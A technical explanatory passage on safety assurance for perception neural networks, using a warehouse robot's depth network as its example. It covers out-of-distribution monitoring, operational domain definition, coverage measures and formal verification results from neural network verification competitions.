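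Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested this method and two more elaborate ones on four networks trained on CIFAR-10. They mixed ordinary test photographs with 10,000 images from each of three unfamiliar sources, then set each monitor to reject 95 percent of the unfamiliar images. The table shows how many ordinary photographs the monitors also rejected.

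| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary photographs also rejected |
|---|---|
| Photographs from a set with 200 categories | 46 to 72 percent |
| House numbers | 10 to 67 percent |
| Random noise, three of the networks | 0.5 to 27 percent |
| Random noise, the fourth network | 98 to almost 100 percent |

On the fourth network, two of the methods gave a noise image a higher anomaly score than an ordinary photograph only about 6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The network apparently assigned higher confidence to noise than to photographs of the things it was trained to recognise, so even extreme inputs are not always easy to detect.

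A robot with a monitor like this would spend much of its time standing still. Suppose one image in 1,000 is out-of-domain and the monitor matches the best result on the unfamiliar photographs. Among 10,000 images, it would catch nine or ten of the ten out-of-domain ones and reject about 4,600 good ones. Henriksson and colleagues adjusted each method only once, not separately for each network, which may have made the results look worse. The results also predate current methods and come from small photographs, so they are a poor estimate of how a monitor built today would perform on a depth network. But they show that developers have to measure both detections and false alarms on the network they intend to use.

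### What should follow detection

When the monitor rejects an image, the component should signal explicitly that it has no usable depth image, rather than pass the depth network's distances to the stopping check as if they were valid. The conventional software should then respond in a way its designers fixed beforehand. On a level floor, the obvious response is to stop. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designers might have the software hand control to the pilot or switch to another sensor.

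Waiting for several rejections before stopping the robot avoids some unnecessary stops, but the robot keeps moving in the meantime. In the earlier braking example, waiting for the third rejected image in a row would use up 20 of the 70 centimetres of margin. A designer could instead slow the robot at the first rejection and stop it at the third, which would waste less time on a false alarm than stopping at the first.

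Werner and colleagues want the description of a system's use to include scenarios it wasn't designed for, so that users understand its fallbacks. In the warehouse, the description would also cover who may restart the robot after a stop and what they must check first. If the robot restarted whenever one image looked normal, it might creep through smoke a few centimetres at a time.

### Narrowing the domain on paper

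A sceptic might object that this lets developers exclude any conditions their network handles badly. If tests show that the network misjudges crouching workers, the developers can delete "crouching" from the table. If they delete enough conditions, only an empty aisle at 400 lux remains, and almost any network is robust there. EASA even permits developers to narrow the component's ranges to suit its performance.

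An exclusion creates a duty to enforce it. In the scheme Werner and colleagues propose, nobody may operate the system under excluded conditions, and if such conditions arise during operation, someone or something must deactivate it. Excluding light below 100 lux is therefore legitimate if a light sensor stops the robot in darker corners. This exclusion reduces deliveries, which gives the developers a reason to improve the network instead. Excluding mirrors is harder to justify because it depends on staff inspecting the warehouse and keeping mirrors out.

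Crouching workers are different because the robot would have to recognise them in order to stop for them, and this is close to the task at which the network fails. A separate sensor that detected them could trigger the stop itself, so the exclusion would be unnecessary. Forbidding workers to crouch would not help either, since people drop things and pick them up. An exclusion is credible only if something other than the network can tell when the condition occurs, or can reliably prevent it. (Predictable misuse can also force developers to put an excluded condition back into the domain.)

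Leaving an attribute out of the table does not narrow the domain either. Werner and colleagues assume that an unlisted attribute does not affect the system, and they require developers to validate that assumption. If the table does not mention polished floors, the developers have in effect claimed that the network works on them. A worker's reflection in a wet aisle is then an in-domain input, and a wrong distance counts as a failure.

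## Measuring coverage with data and tests

Once developers have defined the robot's domain, they can measure how much of it their data and tests have reached. Coverage expresses this as a fraction:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of members of } D \text{ that the data or tests have reached}}{\text{number of members of } D}$$

The set $D$ could contain single conditions, pairs of conditions, combinations of all the conditions or every possible image. A figure such as "95 percent coverage" is meaningless unless $D$ is specified. The figure also depends on what counts as reaching a member of $D$, and most methods require only one image.

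### Counting combinations

Suppose the developers choose four values for each of the robot's eight attributes. Light could be 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 lux, and people could be absent, standing, crouching or lying down. There are then $4^8 = 65{,}536$ full combinations. If staff needed ten minutes to arrange each scene, testing them all would take more than five years of working days.

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that every small group of values occurs together in some test. The numbers of pairs and triples are

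$$\binom{8}{2} \times 4^2 = 448 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{8}{3} \times 4^3 = 3{,}584$$

Each test sets all eight attributes and therefore covers 28 pairs, so covering 448 pairs takes at least 16 tests. Sixteen are still too few, because they would have to cover every pair exactly once, and each value would then occur in exactly four tests. The first test would share each of its eight values with three other tests, giving 24 shared values among only 15 tests. At least one of those tests would share two values with the first and so repeat a pair. Programs that build such lists typically produce lists of 20 to 30 tests for a problem of this size.

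The coverage of a list of 30 tests that includes every pair depends heavily on the denominator:

| Denominator | Size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 32 | 100 percent |
| Pairs of values | 448 | 100 percent |
| Triples of values | 3,584 | At most 47 percent |
| Full combinations | 65,536 | 0.05 percent |
| Black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels | A number with about 740,000 digits | Practically zero |

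Pairwise testing can miss any failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the depth network misjudges a worker only if the worker is crouching, the light is at 100 lux and the lens is dirty. The list includes every pair of these conditions but may not include all three together. Thirty full combinations chosen at random would miss this triple 62 percent of the time. The list also omits anything missing from the table of attributes, such as the colour of a worker's jacket.

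Some pairs cannot occur within the domain. The limit on motion blur keeps the robot to 0.45 metres per second at 100 lux and 0.9 at 200 lux. If the four speeds are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 metre per second, this rules out four of the 16 pairs of light and speed. The total number of pairs falls only from 448 to 444, but the number of full combinations falls by a quarter. Developers should apply such limits before they build the list of tests. If they delete the impossible tests afterwards, they also lose the other pairs that those tests covered.

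### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it covers every condition it should, and representative if those conditions occur in it as often as developers expect in operation. A complete data set can still be unrepresentative because its proportions are wrong, and one with the right proportions overall can still miss a condition entirely.

| People in the image | Expected in operation | Balanced set | Proportional set |
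|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 percent | 250 images | 901 images |
| Standing | 9 percent | 250 images | 90 images |
| Crouching | 0.9 percent | 250 images | 9 images |
| Lying down | 0.1 percent | 250 images | 0 images |

For this attribute, the balanced set is complete but not representative. The proportional set is representative, but it is incomplete because it contains no worker lying down. A random sample of 1,000 images from normal operation would have the same gap about 37 percent of the time.

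The balanced set is more useful for finding rare failures, and developers can still use it to estimate how often the network errs. Suppose the network fails on 25 of the 250 images with a worker lying down and on no others. Its raw error rate on the set is 2.5 percent. Weighting each condition by its expected frequency, which is 0.001 for a worker lying down, gives an error rate of $0.001 \times 0.1$, or 0.01 percent. Weighting can't correct the proportional set, because it has no images of a worker lying down from which to estimate the error rate for that condition.

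EASA's objectives for machine learning ask for both properties. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, link them to four items in EASA's concept paper:

- DA-04 asks developers to write down their requirements for the completeness and representativeness of the data.
- DM-07-2 concerns checking that the data follow the distribution the developers prescribed.
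- DM-08 concerns checking that the test data cover the whole ODD, with the necessary level of both properties.
- LM-16 anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters.

EASA does not say what level of coverage is necessary or how to calculate it. Its MLEAP research project proposed a grid for selecting suitable methods, and EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation.

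### Checking the proportions

To assess representativeness, developers need a target distribution for each parameter. Stefani and colleagues prefer to take it from real operational data, then from representative simulations, then from a physically reasonable assumption, and last from expert judgement or existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the parameter as undefined.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the data depart from the target. If $P(x)$ is the target share of bin $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its share of the data, the divergence is

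$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions match. Stefani and colleagues suggest calling a value below 0.05 excellent and a value of 0.5 or more a failure, but these limits are not EASA guidance.

With natural logarithms, the balanced set has a divergence of 1.03 from the expected frequencies, which is a clear failure. The formula doesn't work for an empty bin, so Stefani and colleagues give such bins a share of one in a million. The proportional set then scores about 0.006, which is excellent, even though it has no worker lying down. Workers lying down are so rare that their absence hardly affects the sum. Stefani and colleagues therefore require at least one data point in every bin before they consider the divergence.

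They applied their method to 1.97 million rows of simulation data for each of two experimental systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They first tried the chi-squared test, a standard test that EASA mentions, but it rejected even the parameter that matched its target almost perfectly. For a given small mismatch, the test statistic $\chi^2$ grows in proportion to the number of rows $n$, so a large enough data set fails over trivial differences. They replaced it with Cramér's $V$, which removes this effect:

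$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n}$$

The results for the climb-or-descend system were:

| Parameter | Bins reached | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Cramér's $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | 89.65 percent | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Aircraft's own vertical rate | 64.35 percent | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100 percent | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |

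Data can cover most of an input's range without matching the target proportions. The altitude data reached nearly 90 percent of the bins but lay mostly within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. For the turning system, the data reached 99.41 percent of the bins for the other aircraft's bearing, but the divergence was still 1.1164.

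The failures may also reflect poor targets. Stefani and colleagues chose the targets by expert judgement and acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small altitude differences. A developer who follows this method could therefore discard good data because of a wrong guess about operating conditions.

They also check only one parameter at a time. Suppose half the robot's images should be dim and half should contain a person. A data set could meet both targets while showing people only in bright light. The robot's developers would also have to check combinations of parameters to notice that no image shows a person in dim light. The study compares distributions but does not measure whether the collision-avoidance networks made fewer errors where the data matched the target.

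### Graded measures in TR 5469

TR 5469 relates the amount of coverage to the risk. Annex C, in which ISO/IEC collect possible measures from another publication, grades them by the level of the requirement, and each level adds to the one below it:

| Level | Coverage of identified risks | Diversity of data for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Some data for each major risk factor, and for combinations with serious ones | Check sources and sampling for bias, and check that each case has enough data |
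| Middle | In principle, every pair of values for particularly relevant risk factors | Estimate how often each case occurs and compare the data with the estimate |
| High | A separate standard for each risk as appropriate, such as pairs or triples | Measure coverage within each case, for example by looking for unintended correlations |

For the robot, the low level would require some images of crouching workers and some of dim aisles, plus any combinations rated serious in the risk analysis. At the high level, the developers might require every triple of values for risks that lead to a collision, but only every pair for risks that lead to an unnecessary stop. A check for unintended correlations might reveal that every crouching worker in the data is next to a yellow forklift. The network could then have learned to respond to the forklift rather than the worker.

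Developers can also relax the coverage standard at the low level if they cannot get enough training data for a case. They then have to record which cases they will check individually when they test the whole system. This is sensible for conditions that are dangerous to stage, but it leaves the checking to a later test, which may cover only a few examples.

The annex gives no minimum number of images for a pair or triple. Elsewhere, TR 5469 ties the amount of test data to factors such as the intended risk reduction and the complexity of the domain. It also states that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour for each risk. Meeting the highest grade is therefore evidence about the data, and developers still need to measure the network's errors.

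### Reducing the denominator

Full coverage becomes more realistic if developers can justify leaving some combinations out. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method that does this in five steps:

1. Group related parameters. The type and intensity of rain could become one parameter, for instance, provided the grouping hides no difference that matters for safety.
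2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics, while others are statistical and have to be estimated from data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical, and keep those whose relevance is uncertain.
4. Divide each parameter's range into bins, with smaller bins where a parameter matters more for safety.
5. Check whether at least one data point lies in every remaining combination of bins. If not, simulate the missing ones and check again.

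A combination known to be rare still counts in the denominator unless the certification authority agrees to ignore combinations below some probability. The method also does not cover categories with no natural order. For the robot, it could handle light and speed, but surfaces and posture would need separate treatment.

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its inputs have the following ranges:

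| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | -1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft's own vertical rate | -3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | -3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine options | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the bins gives 55,296,000 combinations at first and 192,000 after the simplification. Two rules then reduced the number further. Under the first, an altitude difference matters only if the aircraft could still close it in time. A near collision means a difference of at most 100 feet, and the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest relevant difference is

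$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}$$

With ten seconds left, for example, the first rule removes differences above about 633 feet. The second rule removes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together the rules left 76,416 combinations.

About 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations reached 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 percent. After the two rules removed some combinations, the same rows reached 2,001 of the remaining 76,416, or 2.62 percent. Coverage fell because the rules removed more than two thirds of the combinations the rows had reached. Low coverage is unsurprising, since nobody designed the simulations for it. The useful result is the list of 74,415 combinations still to test.

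These figures also show that checking parameters separately can reveal little about overall coverage. In their study of representativeness, Stefani and colleagues found that data from this kind of simulation reached between 64 and 100 percent of the bins for each parameter alone. The ranges and bins differed somewhat from those behind the 3.36 percent figure, but not enough to explain the gap.

Most of the reduction came from collapsing two variables, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the system's previous advice, to one bin each. Stefani and colleagues justify the first because the other aircraft always flew level in their simulations. But a real aircraft can climb or descend, so full coverage of the remaining 76,416 combinations would support a claim only about encounters with level traffic. The same data could have covered at most 58,095 of the original 55,296,000 combinations, or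 about 0.1 percent. The previous advice also matters because the system uses it to avoid contradicting itself from one moment to the next. An error that occurs only after "descend" could go unnoticed if the single test in a bin followed "climb".

The rule about aircraft moving apart is weaker than the rule about altitude, which allows for the fastest manoeuvre the aircraft can make. The weaker rule assumes that aircraft moving apart will continue to do so, but a pilot following a faulty system's instructions could turn a safe descent into a climb towards the other aircraft. Tests that leave out encounters where the aircraft are moving apart would not reveal that fault.

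Stefani and colleagues state that a system does not necessarily work in a covered combination, because coverage means only that somebody has tested it. They refer to an older software engineering model in which a test reveals a fault only if the test runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Coverage can establish only the first of these conditions.

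### Combinations of camera faults

The choice of which parameters to combine matters as much as the number of bins. Shahbeigi and colleagues apply situation coverage, the share of a defined set of operating situations that tests or requirements address, to faults that degrade a camera's image. They sort 22 factors into five types and list every consistent combination of states within each type:

| Type of factor | Examples | Situations |
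|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing differences | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Changes over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Use | Scratches, obstructions | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Unstable power supply | 24 |

The five grids contain 252 situations in total. Ruling out inconsistent combinations reduced the count only for the factors related to use, from 144 to 108. The total is small mainly because the types are kept separate. Combining every situation of one type with every situation of the others would give more than 80 million.

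Keeping the five grids separate leaves out some combinations of factors. Scratches belong to use and low light belongs to the environment, so no grid includes a scratched lens in low light. Stray light on scratches and a weak signal could easily be worse together than either is alone. A team could close this gap with pairwise testing across all 22 factors. Their states form 1,288 pairs and each test covers 231 of them, so a few dozen tests would be enough.

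Shahbeigi and colleagues did not test a network, so they provide no evidence on whether a network that meets the requirements for all 252 situations fails less often.

### Conditions missing from the list

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give an example of nearly complete coverage that missed an important condition. They trained a network to mark railway track in photographs taken from trains and trams, then counted the pairs of labels in their data, such as a type of weather and a type of object. The data contained 712 of 714 pairs, a coverage of 99.7 percent, but the weather labels included only sunny, rainy and cloudy, not fog.

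Sahu and Carlan then added artificial fog to all the test images. They measured the overlap between the areas the network marked and the correct areas, averaged over the types of object, where 100 percent is a perfect match. The average overlap fell from 57.68 percent to 43.87 percent. Artificial fog may be harder or easier for a network than real fog, so the size of the fall in real fog is uncertain. Even so, the problem could not be seen from the figure of 99.7 percent, because a condition that nobody lists is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

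They also point out that a single image is enough to cover a pair, so a developer could return to nearly full coverage by adding one foggy image for each type of object. One image of a worker in fog would show very little about how the network handles other such images. Sahu and Carlan suggest checking how many images represent each condition and correcting the balance.

### Distances and learned features

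Developers can measure how close the data come to each point of the domain instead of dividing parameters into bins. Stefani and colleagues describe several such measures that Hirschle and colleagues examined.

One way to measure coverage is to draw the convex hull, the tightest outline without dents, around all the data points and calculate how much of the domain lies inside. If the two parameters are light and speed, four images at the corners of the rectangle of permitted values would give 100 percent coverage, even if the developers had no images from the interior.

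Another measure counts a small region around each data point as covered. Suppose the range is 100 to 1,000 lux and each image covers 50 lux on either side of its value. If the measure adds up the regions without allowing for overlap, 20 images near 500 lux count as 2,000 lux, or 222 percent of the 900-lux range. They actually cover only about a ninth of it. The result also depends on the chosen radius.

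Hirschle and colleagues had better results with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each data point and adds the bumps together. Places where the total is low have little data nearby. The method scaled better to many parameters and showed developers where to collect more data. For the robot, any measure of distance would also require deciding how different units compare, such as how many lux are equivalent to one percent of dirt on the lens.

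These methods measure distance between the conditions that developers wrote down. Feature-space coverage instead uses features, the numbers that a network's later layers compute from an image. Images that the network treats as similar usually have similar features. Sahu and Carlan mention several ways to use them. Mani and colleagues select tests near the centre of a group of features and near its boundaries. Kim and colleagues measure surprise adequacy, which is how much the network's response to a test image differs from its responses to the training data, and regard more surprising test sets as more adequate.

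Feature-space measures can pick up details that the table of attributes leaves out, such as a jacket's colour or a shadow, but they rely on the network under test. If the depth network cannot distinguish a worker in dark clothes from dark shelving, the two images may have almost the same features. The measure would then count the worker as already covered by images of shelves, even though this is where the network is most dangerous. Stefani and colleagues note that different inputs can have similar internal descriptions, so they consider coverage of features and coverage of operating conditions complementary.

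### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests execute, because tests cannot reveal a fault in a line that never runs. This measure is less useful for a neural network, which runs essentially the same instructions for every image. A test with one image can execute every line of code while checking almost nothing of what the network has learned. ISO/IEC warn that many established testing techniques are inefficient or ineffective for learned components, because the structure of the software no longer corresponds to the structure of the problem.

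In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore*. A neuron is one of the small units of calculation in a network, and it counts as active if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is then

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons that at least one test activates}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

Later measures used larger denominators. *DeepGauge*, by Ma and colleagues, divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another approach counts combinations of active and inactive neurons. 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs, each with four possible combinations, so the denominator is 19,800.

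Sahu and Carlan used this last approach on a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.33 percent of the signs in ordinary photographs. They then generated images to produce the neuron combinations missing from the test set, which brought coverage of the pairs to 100 percent. The network missed 98.33 percent of the signs in the generated images.

The experiment had no control group, so its support for neuron coverage is weaker than it looks. Images altered equally heavily without increasing coverage might have caused just as many errors. Sahu and Carlan also do not report whether people could still recognise the signs. If people could not, the errors would be weak evidence about driving. Adding artificial snow, a much simpler change that an engineer could think of without looking inside the network, raised the share of missed signs to 32.6 percent.

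Harel-Canada and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), had already questioned the assumption behind the measure. They added higher neuron coverage as a goal to programs that generate misleading inputs. Higher coverage led to test sets that revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some output categories over others. A high score therefore does not show that a test is thorough without separate evidence for the network being tested.

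More recent work has not restored the case for the measure. Stefani and colleagues based their 2026 criterion on operating conditions and left coverage of the network's internal descriptions for future research. Their reason for combining the two is plausible, but they report no experiment showing that the combination would reveal more faults.

### Coverage and failures

Coverage might be linked to safety in two ways. A network may make fewer errors in conditions that its training data cover well, and a test set with higher coverage may find more of the errors a network makes. Evidence for the first link would help developers decide which images to collect, but only evidence for the second would justify more confidence in a network that passes a high-coverage test.

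Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tested something close to the first claim. They trained a network that plans a car's path on data from Singapore and evaluated it on data from Boston. They described each scene by nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or following another vehicle, and counted how often the same set of patterns occurred in the Singapore data. If a scene $s$ occurred $c(s)$ times and $n$ occurrences counted as enough, its coverage was

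$$\text{coverage}(s) = \frac{\min(n, c(s))}{n}$$

With $n$ set at 2,000, for example, a combination that occurred 500 times would have a coverage of 0.25. Braat and colleagues multiplied the coverage by one minus a score for the scene's complexity, which depended on the variety of objects, the obstacles and the surrounding traffic. They intended the product to show how far to trust the network in that scene.

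Scenes with higher scores tended to have smaller errors, but the relationship was very weak. The correlations with four measures of error lay between -0.087 and -0.103, where -1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none, so the score accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in errors. One measure, the share of paths that ended more than two metres from the correct point, rose instead of falling between the lowest scores and the middle ones.

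Even this weak relationship may not come from coverage. Simple scenes are easier for most planners, and they also score higher on the coverage measure, so complexity alone might explain it. But the test may also have understated the effect of coverage. Cars drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, and none of the nine patterns records the difference, so two scenes could count as the same even when the correct paths through them were mirror images. Braat and colleagues suggest that their description of scenes omits conditions that affect the planner, and they plan to add more.

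The second claim needs a different experiment. For the robot, developers could train several depth networks with known weaknesses, for instance by leaving all crouching workers or all dim aisles out of the training data. They could then build test sets with high and low coverage and count how many weaknesses each set reveals. The sets would have to be the same size, because a larger set tends to cover more and find more errors. Stefani and colleagues similarly suggest introducing faults deliberately and checking whether the tests in each region detect them.

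## Proving or estimating behaviour over whole regions of input

Each test checks only one image, however well developers spread their tests over a domain. To make a claim about every image in a region, they can calculate limits that the output cannot cross there. If that is too difficult, they can test a random sample and work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Calculated limits come closer to the strict definition, which requires an acceptable output for every input, but for camera images they have mostly covered very small regions.

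### How a proof covers infinitely many inputs

The simplest method of formal verification is interval analysis, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of each single number. Take a tiny network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The expression in the first bracket lies between -1 (when both inputs are 0) and 1 (when both are 1). The expression in the second bracket also lies between -1 and 1. ReLU turns both ranges into 0 to 1, so this short calculation shows that $y$ lies between 0 and 2 for infinitely many pairs of inputs.

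The true maximum is only 1. Raising $x_1$ never lowers $y$, so the maximum occurs at $x_1 = 1$, where $y = x_2 + (1 - x_2) = 1$. Interval analysis gives 2 because it bounds the brackets separately, even though the first reaches 1 only if $x_2$ is 1 and the second only if $x_2$ is 0.

Splitting the region gives a better limit. If $x_2$ is at most 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. If $x_2$ is at least 0.5, the limits are the other way round. In both halves $y$ is at most 1.5, so it is at most 1.5 everywhere. With $k$ equal slices, the slice from $a$ to $a + 1/k$ gives

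$$y \le \left(a + \tfrac{1}{k}\right) + (1 - a) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{k}$$

Five slices prove that $y$ is at most 1.2, and 100 slices prove that it is at most 1.01. In fact $y$ is at most 1, but no finite number of slices proves this.

A verifier is a program that performs such calculations and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval analysis is sound here because $y$ cannot leave the calculated range. Without splitting, it is incomplete because it cannot confirm the true property that $y$ is at most 1.2.

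The warehouse robot stops when its network estimates that a worker is less than 1.5 metres away. A verifier might calculate an upper limit on that estimate over a set of similar images. If the limit is 1.46 metres, this proves that the robot stops for all of them. A limit of 1.7 metres is inconclusive, because the network's highest actual estimate might still be below 1.5 metres.

### The cost of splitting

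Splitting helps only in the right place. If the verifier cuts $x_1$ at 0.5 instead of $x_2$, the piece with the larger values of $x_1$ still has a limit of 2. Without information about which inputs matter, a verifier could halve the range of every input, but $d$ inputs then give $2^d$ pieces. Five inputs give 32 pieces, while the 307,200 pixels of a 640 by 480 black-and-white image give a number of pieces more than 92,000 digits long.

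Verifiers can also split according to what happens inside the network. Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns zero. The tiny network has two ReLUs and therefore four cases. If both are on,

$$y = (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1 - 1 \le 1$$

In the other cases, $y$ equals one of the brackets or zero, so it is also at most 1. Checking all four cases therefore proves the bound, which no number of slices could do. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases (about $2 \times 10^{90}$). Many of them cannot occur, and a good verifier rules out large groups at once, but with every known method the work still grows exponentially in the worst case.

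Newer verifiers reduce the amount of splitting by carrying formulas through the network, so that terms can cancel. For any $z$ between -1 and 1, ReLU($z$) is at most $(z+1)/2$. Applied to both brackets, this gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = x_1 + \frac{1}{2} \le 1.5$$

Here, linear bound propagation gives the same limit as splitting the region once, without the split. The most successful current tools combine this technique with a search that splits a region further only where its limit is still too loose.

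### Aircraft networks with five inputs

An early case with few inputs was ACAS Xu, an aviation system that advises aircraft to turn to avoid collisions. Researchers built 45 networks for it, each with five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, five outputs, and 300 neurons in six layers. The lowest output determines the advice.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks, along with a verifier, Reluplex. Each property specifies a region of the five inputs and a condition the outputs must meet everywhere in that region. The original calculations took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

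Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, making 186 questions. In the July 2026 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each question, and three of them answered all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47 by finding an input that violated it. A refutation can be as useful to developers as a proof because it shows them a specific failure to examine.

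When a component has only a few inputs, a proof can cover every value it will ever receive. Another group of 12 questions concerned networks that certify whether a controller keeps a machine safe. These networks have two to six inputs, and each question covered the entire range of possible states. The best verifiers answered all 12, with six proofs and six refutations.

### Results of the 2026 competition

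The main part of the competition had 24 problem sets with 3,373 questions in total. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 93.8 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. It answered all 1,080 questions in one fairly easy set, which covered sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. On the other sets, it answered 90.9 percent.

The table shows the winner's results on eight of the sets:

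| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
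| Photographs, using vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning verifier answered all 18 questions about a network with 138 million parameters, though some of these questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It left 77 questions open about vision transformers that are about 2,000 times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. On traffic signs, no verifier proved robustness in any of the 45 questions, which covered three images for each of three networks at five sizes of disturbance. For 36 of them, the winner found a disturbed image that the network misclassified.

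The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier that searches for violations and then calculates limits once, without splitting. It found 1,007 violations to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Finding failures is therefore much easier than proving their absence, and most of the proofs depended on more elaborate methods such as splitting.

A claimed proof is harder to check than a claimed violation, which the organisers can test by running the network. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than the competition's winner. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. But the designers of this set had already removed most questions with a known counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. In other sets, the judges rejected ten of ACT's answers.

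Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the judges rejected because it was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that others can check. A safety assessor would then not have to trust the verifier's own code.

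The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. In 2026 there were 11. The problems change from year to year, so solving a higher share of them would not by itself show progress.

### Small neighbourhoods of chosen images

Most proofs for image networks concern local robustness around one chosen image. In the questions about vision transformers, for instance, each colour value in a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels can change by one step out of 255. A single proof covers all of the roughly $10^{1465}$ digital images within this range, but only about one in $10^{5932}$ of the possible images of this size.

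Larger neighbourhoods are difficult because the limits on a neuron's value widen with both the number of inputs and the size of the allowed change. Suppose a neuron adds 3,072 colour values, each multiplied by 0.1 or -0.1. If every value can change by 1/255 of its range, the sum can move by up to 1.2 in either direction, and a change of 8/255 raises this to 9.6. Each layer passes its wider limits to the next, and after several layers they may no longer show whether the output is "stop" or "drive".

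Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks of the same design, trained on small photographs in ten categories. The network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it classifies 66.0 percent correctly under any such change. For the network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

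Wider regions also lack a specification. Nobody can define, in pixels, the set of all images that show a worker 1.2 metres away. Large changes to a single image can also alter the right answer, as they did for the handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

One of the sets in the table comes closer to a robot's real conditions. Each question in it is whether a network still recognises an indoor object after a tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. With movements this small, covering one metre of travel in a straight line would take 50,000 proofs for one scene and one viewing angle. The proofs cover somewhat more than the movement itself, because the designers recorded the highest and lowest value that each pixel takes during the movement and allowed every combination in between. The six refutations may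 therefore involve images that no camera could record.

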